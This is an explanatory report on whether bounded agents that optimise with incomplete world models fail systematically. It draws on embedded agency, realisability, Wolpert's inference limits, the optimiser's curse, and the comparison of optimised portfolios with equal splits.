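# Whether incomplete world models make bounded agents fail when they optimise

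## What does it mean to optimise with an incomplete model?

A bounded agent is a decision-maker with limited memory, computation and data, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program. Bounded agents cannot try every option to see how it turns out, so each relies on a world model, which is whatever the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A world model may be a set of equations, a trained neural network or a rule of thumb. Because the agent is far smaller than the world, its model is usually incomplete, meaning that it omits or simplifies something that affects outcomes. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all faced the question of whether an agent that picks the option its incomplete model ranks best fails in a predictable way, or only makes the ordinary errors of anyone with imperfect information.

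Every option has a true value, V, which is how good it is by the agent's real goal or its designer's, and an estimated value, V̂, which is how good it is according to the agent's model. In the simplest sense, an agent optimises by choosing the option with the highest V̂, but the result it gets is that option's V. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write this choice as arg max, which takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search favours high estimates. An agent that compares a million options applies more of it than one that compares three.

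The idea of the bounded agent owes most to the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argues against the "economic man", who knows his options and their results and can compute which is best. Simon instead described an agent that considers only some of its options and deliberately simplifies its model of the situation until it can handle the computation. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but found that he could examine fewer than 100 if he looked for a clearly good move. He concluded that such an agent should often stop looking for the best option and take one that is good enough. The agent in this report also has a simplified model, but it still tries to find the best option.

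### The dose example

Suppose a grower's profit from a field depends on the dose x of fertiliser:

V(x) = 10 + 4x − x²

Profit is 10 with no fertiliser, rises to 14 at a dose of 2, and then falls, dropping below 10 past a dose of 4. The grower doesn't know the shape of this curve. She has tried only doses 0 and 1, where she measured profits of 10 and 13 without error. She has drawn a straight line through these two points, so her model is V̂(x) = 10 + 3x.

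If she can apply a dose of at most 10, she applies 10, because the line never stops rising. She expects 40 but gets 10 + 40 − 100 = −50. If the spreader holds at most 1.5, she applies 1.5, expects 14.5 and gets 13.75, close to the 14 she could have earned with the ideal dose of 2.

She used the same model both times, and only the range of options changed. The line overstates profit by x² − x, which is zero at the two doses she measured, 0.75 at a dose of 1.5, and 90 at a dose of 10. (Between 0 and 1, it slightly understates profit.) Because the line rises, she picks the largest dose available, and if that dose is above 1, it is also where the line overstates profit most. So whether her model is good enough depends on which doses she may choose from.

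Ken Binmore makes a similar point about geometry in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). Greek geometers who measured triangles in a field would have confirmed that the angles add up to 180 degrees, but the rule fails badly for a triangle drawn across a large part of the globe. The geometer has no reason to seek out large triangles, though, whereas the grower's way of choosing a dose leads her straight to large ones. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* says that optimisation in general tends to push things into new regimes, and connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure.

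### Three claims about failure

"Optimising a wrong model goes badly" can mean that the chosen option turns out worse than expected, that it is worse than the best option available, or that it is worse than doing nothing. People often conflate these claims. The dose example shows how they differ, with a dose of 0 as "doing nothing".

| Largest dose allowed (the grower picks it) | Expected profit | Actual profit | Disappoints? | Worse than the best allowed dose? | Worse than doing nothing? |
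|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 11.75 | no | no | no |
| 1.5 | 14.5 | 13.75 | yes, by 0.75 | no | no |
| 3 | 19 | 13 | yes, by 6 | yes, by 1 | no |
| 10 | 40 | −50 | yes, by 90 | yes, by 64 | yes, by 60 |

The failures in this table appear in order as the range widens, but only because of how the example is set up. If a model overrates every option by exactly 10, every choice disappoints, but the ranking is right and the agent still picks the best option. If a model values option A at 5 and option B at 4, when A is really worth 5 and B is worth 8, the agent picks A and gets exactly what it expected. It ends up with 3 less than B would have given it, and has no sign that anything went wrong. The only implication that always holds between the failures is that an option worse than doing nothing is also worse than the best available, provided that doing nothing was one of the options.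 A proof that optimisers will be disappointed therefore doesn't show that they would have done better by doing nothing.

The second and third claims depend on whether the model ranks options in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a complete rule for acting) strictly above another when the reverse is true in the actual environment. For doses from 0 to 2, the grower's line and the true curve both rise, so the line ranks every pair of doses correctly even though it gets the amounts wrong. Allowing a dose of 3 introduces the first reversals, because the line ranks 3 above 2 while the true curve is lower at 3.

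A failure is systematic if the loss runs in a predictable direction and does not average out over many decisions. The first grower's failure is systematic because, with a hundred identical fields and a maximum dose of 10, the loss compared with the best dose is 64 on every field, or 6,400 in all. A second grower, who knows the true curve but cannot foresee the price at harvest, makes only ordinary errors. She earns more than she expected in some years and less in others, and over many years her average comes out near her estimate.

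Whether a loss is predictable depends on who is predicting it. The first grower cannot predict hers from the line she drew. Simon contrasts acting rationally within one's limits with action "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model", and someone with that more complete model could predict the loss. But predicting it doesn't require knowing the full curve. A neighbour who knows only that too much fertiliser eventually harms a crop could say in advance that the forecast of 40 is too high. A bounded agent might well have similar rough knowledge about its own model, even when it has no better model to use instead.

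### How a model can be incomplete

The grower's model has the wrong functional form. It includes the right variable but represents a curved relationship as a straight line. A model can also leave a variable out, such as the fertiliser that washes into a stream and kills the fish she sells. Or it can use coarse categories, treating all her land as "field" when sandy and clay soils respond differently. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents need high-level models of this kind, which contain tables and chairs instead of atoms, and that models at different levels may contradict one another.

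In a fourth kind of incompleteness, an agent has the right equations but lacks the time to work out what they imply. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent knows the true physics and starting conditions of its world but can infer the consequences only very roughly. Standard decision theory does not allow for this. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972), noted there that a perfectly logical person could not be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can settle, and so would know every digit of pi.

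Finally, a model can leave out possibilities that nobody conceived, whereas a model with coarse categories still covers every case, though imprecisely. Simon complained that the classical rules of choice have no room for "unanticipated consequences", because they require the chooser to list every outcome beforehand. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light do not simply add.

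An incomplete model can be harmless. The second grower loses no profit by leaving rainfall out of her model if it gives the right average profit for each dose and she must choose the dose before she knows the weather. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong and concluded that "it is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." For an optimiser, though, a detail that is safe to leave out when the range of options is narrow can become important when the range grows, as the curve in the grower's profits did.

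### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

Agents usually hold several hypotheses and are unsure which is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) divides uncertainty into risk, ambiguity and misspecification, following Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). An urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the first two. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A bet on red involves only risk, since the chance of winning is one in three. A bet on black involves ambiguity, because the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, though one of those 61 hypotheses must be true. Ellsberg's example doesn't include misspecification, but the gambler would face it if someone had also slipped in a few green balls, because all 61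 hypotheses would then be false.

Ordinary uncertainty here covers risk and ambiguity, where the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A misspecified model leaves the truth out. Updating then can't select the truth, because it only shifts confidence among the hypotheses already in the model.

The dose example shows the difference. Suppose the first grower tries a dose of 2 and earns 14. If she considers only straight lines, the one that best fits her three points (by least squares) has slope 2. She still applies 10, now expecting about 30, and still gets −50. If she had considered all parabolas from the start, she would have begun with more doubt, since infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. She could then have used the same third measurement to identify the correct curve exactly.

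Realisability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant state it for a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. The agent must give the true environment at least some probability at the start. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues trace the assumption in decision theory to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work. They compare the correct model to the phoenix in an old libretto, which everyone agrees exists but nobody can locate, and they consider the assumption often questionable.

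The realisability assumption matters a good deal, though more for action than for prediction. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian's predictions have a guarantee even when every hypothesis is false. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, the agent's total score falls short of that of any hypothesis on its list by at most log(1/p), where p is the probability it first gave that hypothesis. For a hypothesis that started at one in a thousand, the limit is about 10 bits over the agent's whole life. Demski and Garrabrant know of no matching guarantee for actions. The existing proofs that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, acts well all assume realisability. The grower's case suggests why prediction and action differ here. The guarantee covers predictions of what the agent goes on to observe,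 but her choice depended on a prediction about a dose she had never tried.

An agent, like the grower, may have a misspecified model without suspecting it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study a more cautious decision-maker, who uses a set of models but fears that none of them is correct. This fear can guide a choice only if it is limited. Hansen and Marinacci warn that if we allow too many ways for a model to be wrong, we may have little of value to say about the decision.

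### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that real people could not fully apply his theory. In it, a person lists the possible states of the world, treats each act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Taken to its limit, this means choosing one policy now for every detail of the rest of one's life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", and added that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. They can, however, apply the theory within a "small world", a simplified decision problem made by ignoring some distinctions between states. If the small world contains only the brown egg from a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" describes its state completely, but in the larger world of all twelve eggs the same sentence covers 2¹¹ states.

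The consequences in a small world are simplifications too. Savage imagines a man called Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible is really another gamble, because it is worth much more to Jones if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, but in the small world all three options count as settled outcomes.

Savage showed that a person can be perfectly consistent inside a small world and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones has a one-half probability of going on the holiday, and that the convertible is worth 3 to him if he goes and 1 if he stays. A ticket that wins the car if he goes is then worth 1.5 to him, and one that wins it if he stays is worth 0.5, so he rightly prefers the first. Anyone who treats the car as a fixed prize will infer from his choices among such tickets that he thinks the holiday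 has a probability of three quarters (1.5 out of a total of 2). His choices among those tickets are sound, but the three quarters is wrong and would cost him money if he used it to price a bet that pays in cash.

Binmore argues that later economists dropped Savage's restriction and treated the theory as the rational way to choose everywhere. That includes what *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) calls a large world, where the agent does not anticipate everything that may matter. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a small world with the wrong probabilities. But he admitted that he had no usable test for one, because the condition he derived refers to the full "grand world" that the small world was supposed to replace. He also had no general criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

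## Must an agent's model of the world be incomplete?

One more measurement and a wider set of hypotheses would have corrected the grower's model. Demski and Garrabrant argue that some incompleteness is permanent, because an agent that is part of the world has no room for an exact model of it.

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the argument with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, as people, firms and robots do. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

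Emmy is part of her world, so a complete model of that world would have to include every detail of Emmy. Her model is part of her, so her self-model alone would have to be as big as she is, leaving no space for the rest of the world. Emmy therefore cannot store even one exact hypothesis about her world. This means the true world is missing from her hypotheses from the start, so realisability fails.

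AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is in Alexei's position. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). AIXI works out how much reward each course of action would bring under every program that fits its experience so far, averages the results using the weights, and picks the best action. No computer can carry out this calculation, even with unlimited time. AIXI is therefore more powerful than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world with an AIXI in it.

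Researchers disagree about how much an embedded agent can learn from such an ideal. In the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of this part of the argument, one reader objected that the ideal searches over all practical strategies, which is not itself a practical strategy, while any real agent just follows one of them. Another reader replied that a chess program cannot follow every line of play to its end, but plays well by looking a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. Demski and Garrabrant find AIXI worth understanding, but they think embedded agents face problems that approximating AIXI would not solve.

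### Predictions that change the outcome

One of those problems is self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate, however skilled the mapmaker or large the map.

A prediction that affects its own subject can still be accurate, as long as some prediction would remain correct after people reacted to it. Suppose builders always put a road one kilometre further from the river than the map shows. No map of the road can then be right. But if they always put the road halfway between where the map shows it and a village, a map that shows it running through the village will be right.

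In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) defined an "inference device" as anything that someone can set up with data, a program and a question, and that ends by answering yes or no. He proved that every such predictor faces at least one yes/no question that it isn't guaranteed to answer correctly, however it is set up.

To see why, suppose a computer must display its answer to a question at noon. Take every state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display, and let S be the set of states that the laws of physics turn these into by one o'clock. Ask the computer whether the universe will be outside S at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside S, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe will be outside S, so that answer is wrong too, provided the laws are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same one. A faster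 computer would not help, and neither would loading the correct answer into its memory beforehand, because either answer would be wrong once displayed.

Wolpert presents this as a limited refutation of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that an intellect with enough knowledge of the present could predict the entire future. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. It is also narrow, because Wolpert proves that for each question there is a device that can answer it. He notes that the limits often don't matter in practice, since people usually want answers to particular questions, not all possible ones. The grower's question about fertiliser, for example, is not about her own forecast.

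### Agents that model one another

A second device could answer the question that the first cannot. But in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert restates another theorem, that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable, roughly, if any set-up of one is compatible with any set-up of the other. Agents that compete or cooperate often try to infer each other.

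Even rock-paper-scissors causes this difficulty. If each player could predict the other better than chance and used the prediction to win, each would be in the position of both the mapmaker and the spiteful builders. Game theorists avoid the contradiction with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, each player picks each move with probability one third. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this approach works by starting with players who already know what their opponents are like. It doesn't explain how the players could have learned this.

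A player who learns by Bayesian updating must start by giving some probability to the opponent's actual way of playing. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth", and it is realisability applied to games. It is harder to satisfy than ordinary realisability because the opponent is also learning, so the opponent's behaviour depends on beliefs about the first player. If Ann predicts Bob by simulating his reasoning, and his reasoning includes simulating hers, neither finishes.

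Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a general solution in 2015, called reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer such questions about machines that consult it, so questions about those machines require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult it. When any definite answer would make itself false, it answers at random, much as rock-paper-scissors players choose their moves at random. Ann and Bob can then ask the oracle about each other instead of simulating each other, and each can include the other among their hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these agents need unlimited computing power, just as AIXI does. The solution shows that agents can model one another without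 contradiction, but not how a bounded agent could do it.

### Knowing the laws but not what follows

Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for an agent's doubt about what the laws it knows imply. It interferes with learning as well as planning. Suppose the grower has the correct equations for her soil but can't solve them before the harvest. When she measures a profit of 13, she can't tell whether this is evidence for or against the equations, because she doesn't know what profit they imply.

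Kurt Gödel's work limits how well an agent can treat unsolved mathematical questions like unknown facts about the weather, giving each possible answer a probability and updating whenever a proof comes in. He showed that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of axioms leaves some statements undecided, and no program can consistently fill in all the gaps. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, as a result, no program can give probabilities to all statements in a way that fits everything the axioms imply. Any prior that a computer can hold is therefore wrong somewhere before any evidence arrives. As the agent updates on more proved facts, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling.

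Logical uncertainty also weakens a standard argument for Bayesian reasoning, that nobody can offer a Bayesian a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose the Bayesian money. An agent can rule out every Dutch book only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Otherwise, someone who has worked out more of those consequences can win money from it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the agent be protected against bets that rest on facts it could compute quickly. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as an early attempt. They also observe that human mathematicians seem to cope with unproved conjectures about as well as with any other uncertainty, though nobody can fully explain how.

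### Is a part always smaller than the whole?

The weakest step in the argument about Emmy is the move from "inside the world" to "smaller than the world". A part can need a longer description than the whole. A one-line program can print every million-digit number, yet most of those numbers have no description much shorter than a million digits. Similarly, a world with simple laws and a simple beginning could have a short, complete description, and an agent inside that world might have room to store it.

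A self-description can be complete without containing an endless series of further self-descriptions. For example, "quines" are programs that print their own full source code. A quine holds a piece of text and prints it twice, once as its instructions and once as the quoted text that the instructions work on. Demski and Garrabrant use this trick themselves in an example where the agent and its universe are two programs that refer to each other.

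Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that if a computer could calculate a universe's future, and that universe can contain a general-purpose computer, then a computer inside the universe can simulate all of it, including itself. So a system can, in principle, hold an exact model of a world that contains it. But the proof allows the computer to keep adding memory without limit. The simulation also runs more slowly than the universe, so it would show events only after they had happened, which makes it little use for choosing what to do.

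Real agents have finite memory, and a simple count supports Demski and Garrabrant. If the world outside an agent contains m switches, and any combination of on and off is possible, the agent needs at least m bits of memory to record them all. It needs fewer only if some combinations never occur or follow from others. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that the real world has this kind of regularity. Photographs and sound recordings don't look like random noise, which is why people can compress them.

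So the objection has force against an argument about storage alone, but it is much weaker once the agent has to compute something from what it stores. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the length of a description from the computation needed to use it. In a chess endgame with few pieces, a short set of rules determines whether each position is won, drawn or lost, but working out the answer for every position takes an enormous amount of computation. A player who has a table of the answers can skip that computation, but has to store the table.

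Sunehag also gives an example with exact numbers. A program accepts only one string of n binary digits, and an agent looks for it by trying the strings in order. If the right string comes last, the search takes 2^n tests, and each leading digit the agent is given in advance halves that number. For 40 digits, the search takes about 1.1 trillion tests with no help and about a million if the agent knows the first 20. The problem has a short, complete description in both cases, but an agent with time for only about a million tests needs those 20 digits as well as the description. The less an agent can compute, the more information it needs from elsewhere.

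These figures apply to one search method, and Sunehag notes that a different method might be faster. Some worlds allow large shortcuts. In the Game of Life, where simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, the Hashlife algorithm stores the future it computes for each block of cells and reuses it whenever the same block reappears. How much a bounded agent can predict therefore depends on whether its world has such shortcuts and whether the agent knows them. A shortcut may not exist for every question the agent cares about. Even an agent with an exact description of its world will usually be able to use only part of that description in time.

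### The Big World Hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's (2024) Big World Hypothesis rests more on observation than on logic. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports it as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. One possible reason is that an agent's rivals and customers get better computers too. The hypothesis does not cover every problem, since a program with a complete endgame table, for example, is not small compared with the endgame.

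*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), according to which large trained models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, agents trained in good enough simulators might learn the function that generates the real world. But they would still have to compute with it, so Sunehag's point would apply to them too.

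Later work builds the size difference into formal models. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) uses Rule 110, in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. This simple rule can carry out any computation. The agent sees some of the cells and tries to predict what it will see next, while the hidden cells keep influencing the visible ones. In the experiments, deeper networks predicted more accurately. But the hidden region is endless, so an agent of any size does worse if it stops learning.

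*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as part of a computational environment. The environment can run any program, and every part of it follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a pattern that occupies a finite region. Its capacity cannot exceed the size of that region, so it can never produce every pattern of behaviour. Making the agent bigger does not remove this constraint, since the environment has no upper limit. The constraint does not apply to AIXI, but only because AIXI sits outside its environment and no computer can run it.

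Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that their agent does worse if it stops learning, but this result depends on the goal they give it. The agent seeks "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past behaviour. An agent with that goal must keep finding new things to learn, whereas a thermostat in the same world could stop learning and still keep the room warm.

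### From prediction to choice

An agent can have an inexact model of the world without choosing worse because of it. The grower who ignored rainfall had an inexact model and lost nothing by it. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argued that size matters because of a theorem by Conant and Ashby, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." On this reading, an agent whose model does not match the world exactly will choose suboptimally, which is too strong a claim.

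A complete model does not guarantee a good choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and has the full source code of itself and its universe. The universe pays whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent would get $5 and would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its condition is false. The agent's logic can therefore establish that a proof of the statement would make it true. Martin Löb proved that whenever a system can establish this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough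 therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

An agent whose description of the world has no gaps can still fail because of how it reasons about an action it is not going to take. A bounded agent cannot predict everything exactly, but that alone does not show that it decides badly, because errors in a model harm a decision only if they change which option the agent picks.

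## Why do errors favour the option that looks best?

The grower's straight line overstated every dose above 1, so large doses disappointed her. But an agent should expect disappointment even if its estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if an agent takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option will on average be worth less than estimated. They called this the optimiser's curse.

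Suppose the grower tests three new seed varieties, each on one small plot. All three are as profitable as the seed she already uses, so each has a true value of 0. Some plots have better soil than others, so her estimates have random errors, which follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The variety that does best in the trial probably had a good plot, and its advantage will vanish on ordinary land. Its estimate averages 0.85, so she should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

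Her expected disappointment grows with the number of varieties, though more and more slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 varieties, about 2 for 30 and about 3.24 for 1,000.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V̂(k) − V(k) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b)

because k has at least as high an estimate as b, and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since b is the same option however the estimates turn out, and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that it averages exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normal, or that they are independent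 of one another.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. When builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

### The top-ranked option may still be the best

The curse concerns the forecast, and Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that it does not mean the optimiser decides badly. The dose example separated three claims about failure, and the theorem proves only the claim that the choice will disappoint. The grower with three equal varieties is disappointed, but no other choice would have earned her more.

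Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. As Δ increases, the agent picks the best option more often and is disappointed less. A fault in their simulation exaggerated how quickly the disappointment shrinks, and they published corrected figures in 2007. When Δ is 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. When Δ is 2, it picks the best option 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05.

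The curse is also weaker when options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate overstates the true value by 0.5 on average. If the errors always match, the average overstatement is zero. A wet year that raises the yield on every test plot by the same amount therefore adds nothing to the grower's expected disappointment.

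### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of seed varieties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and the trial errors have standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the average true value of a variety with estimate V̂ is

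m + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (V̂ − m)

This is the posterior mean. If m = 0 and t = s = 1, the fraction is one half, so the grower should halve every estimate. A variety that scores 2 in the trial is worth 1 on average, because half of a typical high score comes from the seed and half from the plot.

With these numbers, the formula also gives the results of a larger search:

| Varieties tested | Average estimate of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best variety |
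|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A grower who takes the estimates at face value is disappointed by an average of 0.60 after testing three varieties and 2.29 after testing a thousand. But the larger search also finds her much better seed, so the greater disappointment here doesn't mean she searched too hard. If she halves the estimates, the average disappointment is zero in every row, and she still plants the same variety because halving all the estimates doesn't change their order.

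The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more accurate than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's result, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but it holds fewer coins than the box marked 50.

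The chooser could have suspected this from the labels. The variance of the nine labels is about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. If t² is 5 and m is the average label, the formula lowers the 60 to about 49, so the exact 50 is the better choice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by posterior means does at least as well, on average, as choosing by raw estimates. The proof assumes that the agent's prior (its distribution of true values before the trial) matches the real distribution.

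### When the agent misjudges its own errors

The correction also requires an accurate estimate of the size of the errors. Suppose the grower tests ten familiar varieties and ten novel ones, and true values in both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She assumes that all her errors have a standard deviation of 1, so she halves every estimate. But the novel varieties are more sensitive to soil, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

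The best-looking familiar variety has an average estimate of 2.18. She halves this and expects 1.09, which is what she would get. The best-looking novel variety has an average estimate of 4.87, so she expects 2.43. But the right fraction for novel varieties is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so it is worth only 0.49. She will usually plant a novel variety and do worse than if she had never tested the novel ones.

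A larger search makes this worse. With a thousand varieties of each kind, she expects 5.13 from the best-looking novel one and gets 1.03, while the best-looking familiar one would have given her 2.29. Her loss from choosing the wrong kind grows from 0.60 to 1.27. She tends to choose whichever options have larger errors than she thinks, whether or not they are novel.

In a footnote, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe an extreme version. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The agent measures very good and very bad options exactly, but its estimates of mediocre options, those worth between −1 and 1, have unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2. For an estimate of 10, an exactly measured option must really be worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average. An option worth 1 needs an error of 9, which is only four and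 a half. Almost every option with a very high estimate is therefore mediocre. (The footnote gives their average true value as 0 in the limit. It is in fact 1, since options at the top of the mediocre range need the least luck.)

A prior that is too wide causes a milder problem. If the grower thinks true values vary far more than they do, her fraction is close to 1 and she barely corrects her estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that this is usual, because ignorance makes priors wide. It is harder to say whether an agent with an incomplete model can find the right prior and error sizes at all.

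A second trial is a simpler safeguard. If the grower uses one trial to choose a variety and another to forecast its profit, the forecast is unbiased, because luck in the first trial doesn't affect the second. But this only works for errors that differ between trials. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that it fails when the model has the wrong form.

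Their example is close to the grower's straight line. The true benefit of a treatment rises steadily from zero to a peak at a dose of, say, 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over all doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. The analyst picks the dose of 1, expects 99.5% of the peak benefit and gets nothing. A second data set would produce the same line and the same forecast.

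Bastani and colleagues tested how much this could matter in practice by simulating a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, but a standard method of evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of such programmes had found gains of 22% to 75%, but their method would have shown large gains whether or not the assignments were better than random. This doesn't show that the real gains were zero, and one of the research teams has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions.

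Bastani and colleagues also reviewed ten years of papers in *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. They found 55 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two measured the improvement with a model of the same kind.

### Optimised portfolios against an equal split

Investment offers a test of whether optimising on estimates can do worse than not optimising. The standard mean-variance method estimates each asset's average return, its risk and how it moves with other assets, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. It tends to put the most money into assets whose past returns were high by luck. The 1/N rule uses no estimates and splits the money equally among the N assets.

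DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models, including the basic method and versions designed to reduce estimation error. They used seven sets of real market data and judged each model on returns it had not used for its estimates. They measured return per unit of risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and how much trading each model required. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gains from optimising.

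This is evidence of a real loss, not just an overly high forecast. It does not show that equal splits beat optimisation, because a model that doesn't consistently outperform equal splits may still do so sometimes. The comparison also includes every effect of estimation error, so it does not isolate the effect of selecting lucky assets.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the study by citing a simulation in which an investor with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data before the mean-variance method did better than splitting the money equally. Collins quotes this figure in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut.

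Later researchers proposed optimising rules that they said beat 1/N. Li lists 13 of them and warns that their apparent success may depend on the few data sets on which their inventors tested them. This would be the optimiser's curse again, with investment rules as the options. Li's remedy is to compare the rules over many data sets. An article in the trade magazine Benefits Canada objected that 1/N ignores essential investment knowledge, and that investors can improve optimisation by giving it better inputs. The study does not rule that out, since the basic method it tested takes its estimates from past returns alone. An investor who knows more about the assets has, in effect, a better prior.

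### When more selection stops helping

In the seed trials with equal errors, a larger search always found better seed. Whether this holds under heavy optimisation pressure depends largely on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values.

An agent's estimate of an option's value is V̂ = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Suppose the agent accepts only options whose estimates exceed a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If V and X are independent and both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 most likely combines a true value of 5 with an error of 5, because two fairly rare events are much more likely than one extremely rare event. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution, a high enough estimate most likely comes from an ordinary option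 with an enormous error.

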